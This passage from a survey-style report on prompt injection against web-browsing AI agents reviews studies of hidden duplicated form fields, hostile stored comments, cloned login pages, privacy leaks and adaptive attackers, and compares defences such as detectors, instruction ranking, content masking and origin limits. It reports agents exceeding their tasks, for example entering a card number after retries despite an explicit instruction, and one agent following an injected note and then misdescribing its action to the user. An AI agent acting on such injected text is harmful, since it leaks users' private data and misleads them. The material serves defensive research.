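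A third attack works only against teams of agents. The attacker uses one web page to ask an agent for its role and a second to tell another team member to hand the task back to the agent with that role. This creates a loop that crashes the run in CrewAI, the software that connected the agents. The attack succeeded in 83% of trials with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50% with GPT-5.4, but never with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually detected the suspicious request. Developers might be able to prevent the crash by changing how CrewAI handles unfinished handovers, but making each agent track where its instructions came from is much harder.

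All the teams had the same structure, in which any specialist could delegate to any other, and the user's requests directed the agents towards the attacker's material. The study shows that splitting an agent into specialists can remove protection that the same model provides when it works alone, but a team with a different structure might behave differently.

### Unsafe form filling without injected text

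Wu and colleagues included versions of WebTrap Farm's hostile pages with no text urging the agent to take the harmful action, and some agents still took it. On the injection pages, SeeAct's attack success rate was 50.00% without such text and 49.37% with it. On the deceptive pages, the text version of Browser Use failed more often without persuasive text (41.27%) than with it (36.30%). These are individual examples, not averages over all the frameworks.

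In one task, a form for choosing university courses also had a field for a credit card number. No text on the page told the agent to fill it in, but an agent may treat any field in a form as part of its task. Wu and colleagues suggest that explicit attack text sometimes makes a model more cautious because it resembles examples from safety training. An ordinary field contains no such text to trigger that caution.

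Injected text does make a difference. The researchers used only attack methods and wording that at least two earlier studies had validated, so the models may have learned to recognise them. In tests by Syros and colleagues, tailored text worked far more often than a standard template, and Hossen's agents took the unauthorised action only when the attacker's note was on the page.

Repeated attempts can also make an agent less cautious. In another WebTrap Farm task, Skyvern 1.0 had to complete a job application that asked for a credit card number at the end. Its own description of the goal included an instruction not to provide sensitive information, and it left the card field empty at first. But it didn't notice that the form had been submitted, and kept filling it in again. Over several attempts, it went from describing the field as unsafe to describing it as irrelevant, and finally treated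 it as necessary. It then entered the card number, even though the instruction was still in its prompt.

This is one example, so it doesn't show how often retries cause a leak. But retries would add to the risk even if the agent's reasoning didn't change. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of entering the number on each attempt, it would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of entering it at least once in ten attempts.

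*GapLeak* describes an attack in which a form asks for something the user hasn't supplied but the agent can find. For a product return, the user might provide the item's name and purchase date, while their account contains their full order history. An agent that searches the account for a missing detail also reads other private information. The form has optional fields where the agent can enter that information, and its guidance suggests that extra details could prevent follow-up questions.

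The researchers compared an ordinary return form with one that added this guidance and spread the fields over several steps. In this test, the agent already had access to everything it needed. With Browser Use and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the score for revealing too much about the user rose from 2.6% to 91.9%. With GPT-5.4 it rose from 0% to 85.8%, while three other models stayed at 0%. The wording and layout of a form can therefore cause a large leak with some models, even when the form contains no instruction to abandon the task.

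Across three frameworks, the average score for forms with a missing detail was about 37%. Each score combines how many kinds of private information the agent revealed with how sensitive they were, and counts only completed tasks, so 37% is not the share of runs that leaked data. The researchers treated every optional field as unauthorised. An agent that filled in a family contact on a medical form therefore counted as leaking data, although many patients would want that contact included.

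Agents can also reveal too much on genuine sites with no attacker involved. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave agents shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay, along with background that mixed useful and irrelevant details. For example, a user looking for glucose test strips might also have mentioned a recent divorce. An agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into a search box or by choosing a related filter or product. In 1,080 runs with Browser Use and AutoGen, clicks and other browsing behaviour revealed irrelevant details about five times as often as typed text did.

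### What an attack success rate includes

An attack success rate measures the effect of injected text only when compared with the same agent's rate on the page without it. For SeeAct, the rate was about 0.6 percentage points lower with the text than without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In Hossen's experiment, the rate was 100 points higher with the text. Reporting only the rates with the text would make both injections look effective.

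Many of the experiments described earlier lack such a control, including the one behind the 70% result that Liao and colleagues reported for a duplicated field. That agent was already going to type the name, so the copy's label may have contributed less than its position or its resemblance to the genuine field. The attacker would still have received the name, so the missing control casts more doubt on why the attack worked than on how dangerous it is.

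*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test for injection detectors, has 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. The paper warns that differences between agents can come from how each one receives the page. If a framework drops an aria-label containing the injection before the model reads it, a low attack success rate doesn't measure the model's ability to resist the injection.

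Other differences come from what researchers count as a success and which trials they include. Wu, Hong and colleagues cite WASP as finding attack success rates of 16% to 86%, but the 86% is how often the agent using OpenAI's o1 started the attacker's task. It finished the task in only 17% of tests. In Malla and Siby's tests with GPT-5.2, the forum attack succeeded in 61% of all trials but in 77% of those in which the agent encountered the hostile post.

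Claude Opus 4.5 had an average injection rate of 36.03% in *Harness Matters*, but only 0.5% in the large public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The competition counted every attempt by 464 participants, including early drafts they never submitted for judging. In most scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the agent from revealing the attack in its answer. The two rates have different denominators and definitions of success, so they don't contradict each other.

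### More capable agents are not necessarily safer

Skyvern 2.0 had the ability to do 85.25% of the tasks in WebTrap Farm, the highest share of the six set-ups, but its defence success rate was only 58.01%. Agent-E could do 61.33% and had a defence success rate of 79.76%. Multiplying each framework's ability by its attack success rate gives the share of all tasks that ended in the harmful action:

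- Skyvern 2.0: 0.8525 × 0.4199 ≈ 36%
- Agent-E: 0.6133 × 0.2024 ≈ 12%

In this simple count, Skyvern 2.0 looks about three times as dangerous as Agent-E. Excluding the tasks each agent couldn't do reduces the ratio to about two, so Agent-E looked safer partly because it couldn't operate the pages.

In the *GapLeak* tests with a missing detail, by contrast, much of Agent-E's apparent safety came from its inability to complete the tasks. It completed only 10% to 20% of them, depending on the type, and had low disclosure scores in most of them. But it submitted unauthorised details about the user in 16% to 32% of all runs. A version that was better at completing forms might well have leaked more.

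Guo and colleagues likewise found that agents better at finishing tasks were more likely to complete a fake login. But more capable agents aren't always less safe. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship between a model's score on a difficult science test and its vulnerability. Among the Claude models, the most capable was the hardest to attack. Developers can evidently train capable models to resist injections, but making a model better at tasks isn't enough to make it resistant.

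### Is the model or the framework to blame?

One reason to blame the model is that it has no separate channel for data. None of the 13 models in the competition resisted all the attacks, which supports this view. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues also retested 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and these attacks worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

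The competition also shows that training can make some models much more resistant to attack than others. In the scenarios where agents operated a computer, attacks succeeded in 1.1% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The narrow range of injection rates across models in *Harness Matters* may therefore reflect the models and attacks it tested, and does not establish that the choice of model hardly matters.

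The best evidence that the framework is at fault comes from differences between frameworks running the same model and from experiments that changed a single feature. A model can't check a plan against the user's request if the framework doesn't supply the request, and it can't stop an operation that the framework carries out automatically. Developers can change both of these design choices without waiting for a better model.

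Even researchers who see the model as the root cause recommend protections in the framework. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that developers have to enforce the separation between instructions and data outside the model because they can't enforce it inside. David C recommends safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't depend on a language model's judgement. Dziemian and colleagues also call for building defences into the design of the whole system.

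The model's weakness explains why an instruction on a page can influence an agent at all, and the framework affects how often that influence leads to a harmful action. Some framework features still depend on the model. A reminder of the user's goal helps only if the model gives it more weight than the page, whereas a fixed rule against typing card numbers would work with any model.

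## Warnings, training and detectors as defences

Developers can warn a model about injected text, train it to give such text less weight, or have a separate model screen each page. All three can stop an attack before the agent acts on it, but they are weakest against hostile text that could belong on a genuine page.

### Warnings in the system prompt

A warning is a few sentences in the system prompt telling the model that page text is untrusted and not to obey instructions in it. It adds little to the cost of each call and works with any model. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) found no such warning in the base prompt of Browser Use, a framework for browsing agents. Browser Use also put the page's HTML at the end of the prompt, where models tend to give text more weight than in the middle.

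Other defences change how the framework presents the page. One method tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is "prompt sandwiching", in which the framework repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines strengthened system prompts with "spotlighting", which sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the input.

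The model can still fail to follow the warning. The security company Reco used a system prompt to tell Claude Fable 5 to treat the fields of customer records as passive data and never follow instructions in them. A sales lead then included a fake routing note with an instruction to look up an unrelated company's deals. The agent did so and told the user it was checking for an existing deal. This is one case from a company that sells security products, and it doesn't show how often clear warnings fail.

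General warnings also had almost no effect on the attacks by Liao and colleagues. Guidance that gives the agent something specific to check can work better. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-5-mini leaked far less often when it had the official domain to compare with the link, although this check helps only when the page is at the wrong address.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

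Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed training models to rank instructions by their source. The developer's system message comes first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and the output of tools, which includes web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones and ignore one that conflicts with them or is unrelated to them. If it cannot complete the task while ignoring the instruction, it should refuse to continue.

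The OpenAI researchers generated training examples for both cases. For instructions that fit, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as it would if given the whole request. For instructions that don't fit, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without seeing them. To create web examples, they rewarded a second model for misleading the first with text inserted into search results, then trained the first to answer as if the text were absent.

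The training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack the model wasn't trained on, including injections through tools other than a browser. Describing the same ranking in a system prompt, without the training, worked much less well. Using both sometimes gave the best results.

The main drawback is that a model may start to ignore or refuse harmless requests. This happened more often on two of the paper's tests, both designed to resemble attacks. None of the tests for this problem used a harmless instruction on a web page, so they do not show how the training affects form filling.

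This omission matters because the researchers treated web pages more strictly in training than in their description of ideal behaviour. In that description, a model should follow page text such as "Click here for the Philadelphia 76ers score" if the user wants the score. In the training data, however, they treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore. An agent that applied this rule literally would be unable to use many genuine forms.

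Allowing page instructions that fit the user's task makes forms usable again, but it also allows the duplicated field. The attacker's label doesn't conflict with the user's task, so ranking instructions gives the model no reason to reject it. Ranking is more useful against a comment that tells the agent to email the user's private messages to a stranger, because the user never asked for that.

The ranking also depends on the framework labelling each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives text more influence once it has a privileged label. A framework that passes a page's instructions to another component as part of a trusted plan, as Agent-E sometimes did, therefore undermines the training.

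*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that earlier published methods stopped at three or four levels and proposes one with five. Under Wallace and colleagues' scheme, a shop's own form labels and a stranger's review both rank lowest because the agent receives both as tool output.

### How a page detector works

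A detector is a separate model that examines a page for injections. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Perplexity. The framework marks every tool that can return text from outsiders, such as one that reads pages or emails, and sends the raw results to the detector, which divides long pages into chunks and checks them in parallel. If the detector flags any chunk, the framework replaces the whole page with a notice that it has blocked the content. The notice leaves out the details of the attack so they cannot influence the agent or help the attacker improve the text.

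The researchers built a dataset of 14,719 pages, using 11,039 for training and 3,680 for testing. The hostile and harmless pages both contained features that can look suspicious, such as hidden form fields and HTML comments. The table compares the trained detector with several others:

| Detector | Hostile pages detected (%) | Flagged pages that were hostile (%) | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
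| BrowseSafe | 84.1 | 97.8 | Under 1 second |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 79.2 | 93.0 | About 2 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, largest reasoning budget | 80.1 | 93.5 | 23–36 seconds |
| PromptGuard-2, larger version | 22.1 | 98.3 | 0.19 seconds |

The researchers set BrowseSafe's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of harmless pages, although its published scores imply a rate of about 1.7% on the test pages. A more sensitive threshold would catch more attacks but also block more harmless pages. Sonnet 4.5 refused to classify 669 of the 3,680 pages in the setting shown, and its results count these refusals as detections.

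Detectors were less accurate on realistic pages. Across more than 20 models, average accuracy was 90.2% on pages without misleading features and 81.2% on pages with three. Accuracy was also lower for attacks in camouflaged language (74.6%) than for direct commands (84.9%). Instructions in hidden form fields were easier to detect than visible text rewritten to suit the page.

BrowseSafe performed well on websites it had not seen in training, but its F1 score fell from 0.905 to 0.788 when its training data left out some of the places where an attacker can put an injection. These results cover the detector alone. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that Perplexity had not documented any safety evaluation results for Comet itself.

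### Why "enter the name here" is hard to classify

*WAInjectBench* tested 12 detectors, including combinations, on 991 hostile and 2,707 harmless pieces of text and about 3,000 images. Its text examples from EIA show why detection can be difficult. Of the 248 examples, 62 contained an explicit command, such as the alert in capital letters, and the other 186 were sentences like "This is the right place to input the address".

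The next table shows the percentage of each kind of text that the best text detectors flagged. PromptArmor uses GPT-4o to check whether a text contains an injection, while PromptGuard and DataSentinel are models trained to detect injections. The last row shows the percentage that at least one of the five text detectors flagged.

| Detector | EIA with a command | EIA without a command | WASP posts | Harmless text |
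|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 91.9 | 0 | 60.7 | 0.1 |
| PromptGuard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| DataSentinel | 98.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Any of the five | 100 | 0 | 60.7 | 1.7 |

None of the detectors flagged any EIA sentence that lacked a command. A more capable model might do better with more context, but a detector that receives only the sentence gives it the same score on a genuine form as on a hostile one. If it flagged 90% of attacks that used a certain sentence, it would also flag 90% of genuine forms that used it.

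The evidence that would distinguish a hostile box from a genuine one is elsewhere on the page. The hostile box may be transparent, have the same name as another box, or send its contents to an unfamiliar server. Even these signs can mislead, because a genuine checkout may ask for a recipient's name and a cardholder's name in similar boxes, and many sites send data to outside companies. On a cloned page, the form and its wording may be identical to the original, in which case a text detector cannot distinguish them.

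The false-alarm rates in the table are for pieces of text, and a page usually contains several. For comments and issue reports, the combined detectors wrongly flagged 2.48% of pieces, and each page had 6.717 pieces on average. If errors on different pieces are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a page is:

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 ≈ 0.155

About one harmless page in six or seven would trigger an alarm. *WAInjectBench* did not measure delay, and it tested images and pieces of text outside a working agent.

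### False alarms on real pages

*BrowseSafe++* provides a newer and larger test. About 83% of its injections came from pages that a deployed browsing agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The table compares a small detector trained on this data with three general models, first on HTML and then on the accessibility tree. The detection rates are calculated from the published scores.

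| Detector | HTML: detected (%) | HTML: false alarms (%) | Tree: detected (%) | Tree: false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98 | 1.4 | 92 | 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97 | 14.3 | 96 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99 | 25.3 | 99 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80 | 4.0 | 77 | 4.8 |

The small detector costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models. It takes 0.08 to 0.21 seconds per page, depending on the format.

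Even the detector's 1.4% false-alarm rate could cause problems, because injections are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found explicit injections on about eight public pages in a million. At that rate, the detector would catch about eight hostile pages in every million and wrongly block about 13,500 harmless ones. Injections may be more common on the pages agents visit than on the web as a whole, but they would have to be far more common for most alarms to be correct.

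The high detection rates also apply mainly to injections that models can already recognise. To enter the dataset, a page from the deployed agent had to trigger a classifier or match a list of suspicious phrases. Three large models then voted twice each on whether it contained an injection, and at least four of the six votes had to be yes. This process excluded any attack that those models consistently mistook for an ordinary label. About 96% of the final injections used explicit language, and only 183 of the 38,675 pairs were checkout pages. The test is therefore weak evidence about how well detectors would catch a duplicated field on a payment form.

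### Detecting an injection and following it anyway

*BrowseSafe++* also gave 15 models ordinary tasks on the hostile pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in a separate detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

These percentages include partial compliance, such as adopting a tone that only the injection requested, so they are higher than the rate of serious harm. The system prompt also told the models to finish the task without pausing for confirmation. But the result supports using a separate detector, which can block a page before the agent has to weigh the warning signs against finishing the user's task. Roy and colleagues found a similar failure in agents that voiced suspicion of a scam site and then submitted the user's data.

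### Rates published by developers

Developers now publish prompt injection success rates for many of their models, but the numbers measure different things. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card gives Claude Opus 5 an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario were one independent trial, the true rate could still be up to about 2.3%. The result would apply to duplicated fields or cloned shops only if the scenarios included them. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, so the result is for an older model.

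The security company Gray Swan ran a prompt injection test that was not specific to browsers. Attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an adaptive attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. It tested the model alone, with the original safeguards, and with improved ones. PYMNTS reports that 1% of attacks succeeded with the improved safeguards and notes that this is still a meaningful risk. Anthropic's earlier test of the extension, in August 2025, did include hidden form fields.

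OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are averages over several kinds of material, including emails, web pages, uploaded files and code. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the indirect injection rates as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These are shares of attack attempts, so they are not comparable with a rate after 15 attempts. They also do not separate browsing from other uses, or forms from other pages. OpenAI describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and says it also tested the model in realistic browsing settings.

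### A low rate over many attempts

A low success rate per encounter can still lead to a high overall risk. If an agent has a 1% chance of following an injection each time it meets one, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 encounters is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Attempts are not independent when the same features of a page or model affect all of them. An average success rate of 1% could mean that one attack in a hundred always works and the rest never do. An agent that met the same attack a hundred times would then be at no greater risk than if it met it once.

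VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface with extended thinking. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. If attempts were independent, the chance would have reached 79% after only eight. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%, so they helped but did not stop a persistent attacker.

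If 10,000 agents read the same hostile comment and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is 100, even if the outcomes are not independent. Dependence between the agents only affects how far the actual number might be from 100.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can also change the text after each failure. *BrowseSafe++* automated this process and allowed up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. The table gives the success rates in per cent. The middle column shows the rate expected from 64 independent attempts, each at the original success rate.

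| Model | Original text | 64 independent attempts | Up to 64 adapted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 27 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 73 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 85 | 93 |

Adapting the text made the attack on GPT-5.5 much more successful than independent repetition would have been. It made the attack on Sonnet 5 less successful than repetition would have been, probably because many of its tasks resisted every version. Many of the successes changed only the agent's answer. When the attacker needed the agent to change something else, such as a file or message, the success rates were 29% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Sonnet 5 and 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

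Published defences have often failed against this kind of attacker. Nasr and colleagues defeated 12 of them, with attack success rates above 90% for most, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the 12.

A partial defence can still force attackers to make more attempts. In a further test, *BrowseSafe++* added its small detector to an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector reduced the attacker's success rate from 79% to 60% after eight attempts, and from 94% to 84% after 64. The average number of attempts rose from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each complete failure as 64. The agent also completed 91.2% of harmless tasks, down from 97.9%, because the detector sometimes blocked pages it needed.

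The extra attempts hinder attackers most when they have to make them against real users, because each failure may lead someone to report the page and the attacker may not learn why the text failed. They hinder attackers less if they can practise on a copy of the agent, as MUZZLE does, and then post the finished text on many pages. *Building Browser Agents* argues that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email, banking or company systems. The same detector could be good enough for an agent that only reads public pages and cannot send anything, since a missed injection would do much less damage.

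## Limits on what the agent can read, type and submit

Warnings, training and detectors can all fail, so other defences limit what the agent can do if an attacker deceives the model. A program outside the model hides parts of the page, blocks certain clicks or keeps passwords away from the agent. These limits also stop the agent from completing some ordinary tasks.

Three attacks described earlier are useful test cases: an invisible duplicate of a field on a genuine checkout page, a hostile comment stored on a genuine site, and a cloned site with a fake login page.

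### Hiding text from outsiders

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that replaces each untrusted part of a page, such as a review or comment, with a placeholder that shows only an identifier. The agent still sees the menus, buttons and layout, but none of the text written by outsiders.

If the agent needs something from a hidden review, it sends a question to a second, "quarantined" model, which reads only that element. The agent must choose the type of answer in advance: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one of up to ten listed options. The program rejects anything else. A review telling the agent to log in at a certain address might therefore cause a wrong answer, but its text cannot reach the agent.

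The site's owner decides what is untrusted by labelling it in the HTML. The researchers labelled GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com by hand and needed 15 to 30 rules for each. For sites without labels, a language model can infer them from a copy of the HTML with the text removed, so that hostile text cannot influence the result. The model's published scores imply that it missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab.

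For a test on GitLab, Nikolić and colleagues strengthened WASP's attacks because the originals no longer worked on recent models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the attack success rate was 17% without a defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and 0% with masking. There were only 12 attacker goals, so these rates differ by one or two attacks. The design is a better reason to trust the 0%, because it leaves no route for a written instruction as long as the elements are labelled correctly. When the researchers left one element unlabelled, the issue description that contained the attack, the rate rose to 6%.

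Masking did not reduce task completion in this test or on ten websites the researchers built, but it raised the typical cost of a task by 5% to 84%. On GitLab, four of 41 kinds of task needed free text from an untrusted element, such as a contributor's name or email address, so the agent could complete them only if the user approved the text first. Summarising a Reddit discussion, the task Brave used in its attack on Comet, would need the same approval.

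An attacker can also exploit a wrong answer from the quarantined model. In one example, the user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The agent asks the model whether each hidden project name is "dotfiles" and stops at the first yes. If a hostile project name produces a false yes, the agent invites Marko to the wrong project. Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking all the names and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

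### Disabling what the task does not need

Villa and Tan's defence, Prismata, needs no labels from site owners and also restricts what the agent can click. A language model decides whether the user's task requires each button, link or field, and ordinary code then enforces the decision.

The deciding model receives only the task and the element's "critical path", the chain of elements leading to it from the top of the DOM. Suppose a user wants to order a bow tie and a hostile review contains an instruction to reset the account's password. The review is not on the path to the account settings button, so it cannot influence the decision about that button. The model should classify the button as unnecessary for the task, and the code then disables it.

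A second check moves down the path one element at a time and labels each as the work of the site's developer, a user, a marketplace seller or an outside company. A heading such as "Reviews" usually comes before the reviews, so the model can label the whole branch before reading any of them. Nothing can receive a more trusted label than the element that contains it. An element's final permission is the lower of the two results:

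permission = min(task check, source check)

To defeat both checks, an attacker needs text on the path to the target button with no such heading before it. Villa and Tan examined 90,408 paths to untrusted content on real pages. Only 1,086 led to something an agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those, or 0.1% of all the paths examined, had no earlier sign of untrusted content. Language models helped label this sample, so the figure is an estimate.

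In tests with three kinds of hostile pop-up on WebArena's sites, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the pop-up. When there was no attack, Prismata lowered the agent's task completion rate from 29.9% to 26.6%, or by about a ninth. The agent used GPT-5.4 mini and failed most tasks even without Prismata, so the reduction could be different for a more capable agent.

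Some tasks fail because the labelling model blocks too much. On 20 sampled pages, GPT-5.4 nano blocked about 17% of the elements that a human expert would have allowed. Prismata also makes outsiders' content read-only when the task requires it, and Villa and Tan leave tasks that need full access to such content for future work. For example, an agent answering a comment needs the reply box, and Prismata does not control what the agent types there. An attacker could still use a comment to request private data in the reply.

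### Deciding on one element at a time

Scripts from outside companies often add elements to a page, but the browser treats them as the site's own. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, recorded which script created or changed each element on 1,270 real pages. The browser's standard method missed 58.7% of the elements that outside companies had created or altered, including 90.3% of those that accept typed text.

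Iqbal's defence, INTACT, uses this record and the browser's rules about what each element can do. The model receives the user's task, a single element and a log of the operations chosen so far, but no text from other elements. It decides whether the task needs that element and, if so, whether to click it, type in it or select an option. The program applies the answer only to that element. If a note tells the agent to click another company's link, the note can at most cause a click on itself, which the program rejects because plain text isn't clickable. The program also asks the user before acting on any element from an outside company.

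Iqbal tested the design against a fully deceived agent by telling the model, GPT-6 Luna, to obey injected instructions. An ordinary planner that read the whole page followed the attack on 73.1% of 1,091 pages. With INTACT, 12.8% of attacks led to a proposed action, and each action would have needed the user's consent.

Nearly all of the attacks that got this far used the attacker's own form, with a field that asked for text from elsewhere on the page. The ordinary planner copied the text in 63.2% of these attacks. INTACT never copied it, though it once guessed a word correctly. It usually proposed only clicking the form's "Continue" button. In a separate example, a payment company used a hidden off-screen field to ask what was in the user's shopping cart. The ordinary planner filled it in, while INTACT's model had no access to the cart's contents when it processed the field.

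This isolation protects data in the user's own request less well, because the model receives the request with every element. If the request includes the recipient's name, the model has that name when it processes a duplicated field.

Iqbal did not execute the plans, so there is no task completion rate. A language model rated INTACT's plans suitable for 56.2% of tasks and the ordinary planner's for 59.3%, and reached no verdict on about a third of each. It rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable, twice the ordinary planner's share. The paper estimates that isolation disrupts 3.7% of tasks, but this counts only tasks where the ordinary plan was suitable and INTACT's was not. INTACT cannot, for example, compare prices in different parts of a page, because the model never receives two prices together. INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan, compared with 2.5 seconds for the ordinary planner.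 Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds.

### Limiting the sites an agent can use

In December 2025, Parker described Google's design for agents in Chrome. Google launched the feature, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). For each task, a "gating function" decides which origins are relevant. Some of these are read-only, and on the others the agent may also click and type. The gating function never receives web content, so text on a hostile page cannot reach it directly.

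In Chrome, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no raw page text. Chrome also prevents the agent from opening web addresses its model made up unless they are already publicly known, because a new address could contain stolen data. The list of trusted URLs that Salesforce introduced after ForcedLeak had a similar purpose.

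The design is meant to ensure that a deceived agent can take data only from approved origins and pass it only to those approved for writing. The first version tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and write. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a Google post from August, again describes limiting agents to relevant origins but does not mention the separate read-only list. It adds that Chrome's history now marks pages an agent opened and that companies can apply their data-protection rules to agents.

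Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate or a task completion rate. If a task unexpectedly needs another site and the gating function rejects the site, the task will stop. Parker expected to adjust the limits to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### The designs against three attacks

None of these sources tested all three attacks, so the entries below are inferences from the designs.

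| Defence | Invisible duplicated field | Stored comment | Cloned login page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content masking | Not masked, because the attacker's field has no label | Hidden, but can cause a wrong answer | No guarantee |
| Prismata | Probably allowed, because it resembles a field the task needs | Removed or read-only, with unneeded buttons disabled | No guarantee |
| INTACT | Needs consent if an outside company's script added it | Cannot direct an action on another element | No guarantee |
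| Chrome's origin limits | Allowed, because the site is approved | Cannot send the agent to unapproved sites | Blocked if the gating function rejects the address |

The guarantees of the three research defences depend on an honest site owner, so they don't cover a cloned site, where the attacker writes the labels, headings and scripts. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using masking only on a list of trusted domains, which would exclude the clone.

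They also exclude hostile scripts that can rewrite the page, as do Villa and Tan. The agent in the masking tests worked from screenshots, so it would not have seen an invisible field anyway, but an agent that read the HTML could have. If a shop loads a compromised library from another company's domain, INTACT will attribute the duplicated field to that company, but if the shop hosts its own copy, the field will look like the shop's.

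A similar gap affects stored comments. The site's own server usually sends them, so INTACT would treat a link in a comment as the site's own and could click it without asking. Iqbal describes a related case, in which a site's script displays text fetched from another company, and proposes tracking where such text came from.

An address rule has the opposite strengths. Suppose that a rule lets the agent type a recipient's name only on GameStop's website. A clone is at another address, so the rule blocks it. But if *f* is the genuine field on GameStop's page and *f*′ is the attacker's copy, then:

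origin(*f*) = origin(*f*′)

Any rule based only on origin must allow both fields or block both. Iqbal criticizes Chrome's design for this limitation, since it hides frames from unrelated origins but not elements that an outside script writes directly into the main page. Telling the two fields apart requires other information, such as which script created each one.

The address rule also needs a reliable list of addresses. A model that judges only whether an address seems relevant might accept `converseshop.us.com` for a task about Converse shoes.

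### Passwords that work only at the right address

Password managers already keep such a list. They save each login with its website's domain and offer it only on pages at that domain, however convincing a clone looks. This protects an agent's user as long as the agent never has the password. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the agent received the account details and had to check the destination itself, so a mistake could expose those details.

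Chrome's agent has no direct access to saved passwords, and Chrome asks the user before signing in with one. 1Password works similarly with Claude. According to The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*, the user sees which login Claude is requesting and why, then approves it with a fingerprint or other biometric check. 1Password says that Claude stops reading the page while the login is filled in, and that only logins approved for the current task are available.

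By default, 1Password can offer a login saved for `auth.example.com` on `example.com` and its other subdomains. The company warns that a malicious subdomain or compromised element on a matching site could still expose a login.

Tying passwords to a web address does not protect other personal data. Fu and Wang (2024) note in *Leaky Autofill* that password managers fill in names, addresses and card numbers on any site. The restriction on passwords would not have stopped Comet from giving a saved address and card details to Guardio's fake Walmart shop. It also would not protect personal data that the user includes in the task, as in the LoginTrap tests.

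A login's permissions can also limit what an agent does after signing in. Hossen cites an experiment that replayed the same agent action with broad permissions and with permissions limited to the task. The model's decision was the same each time, but the permissions determined whether the action went through.

### The precedent of browser autofill

Browser autofill could disclose personal data through hidden fields before language models began filling in forms. *Fill in the Blanks* (Lin, Ilia and Polakis, 2020) showed that a form could display one harmless field and collect much more through invisible ones. A person might choose to autofill their email address, and the browser would also enter their home address and phone number in fields they could not see.

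The researchers tested seven ways of hiding a field in Firefox, Chrome, Brave, Edge, Safari and Opera. All six browsers filled fields that were transparent, covered by another element, zero-sized, off-screen or outside the visible part of a container. Firefox also filled fields hidden with the CSS properties `display` and `visibility`.

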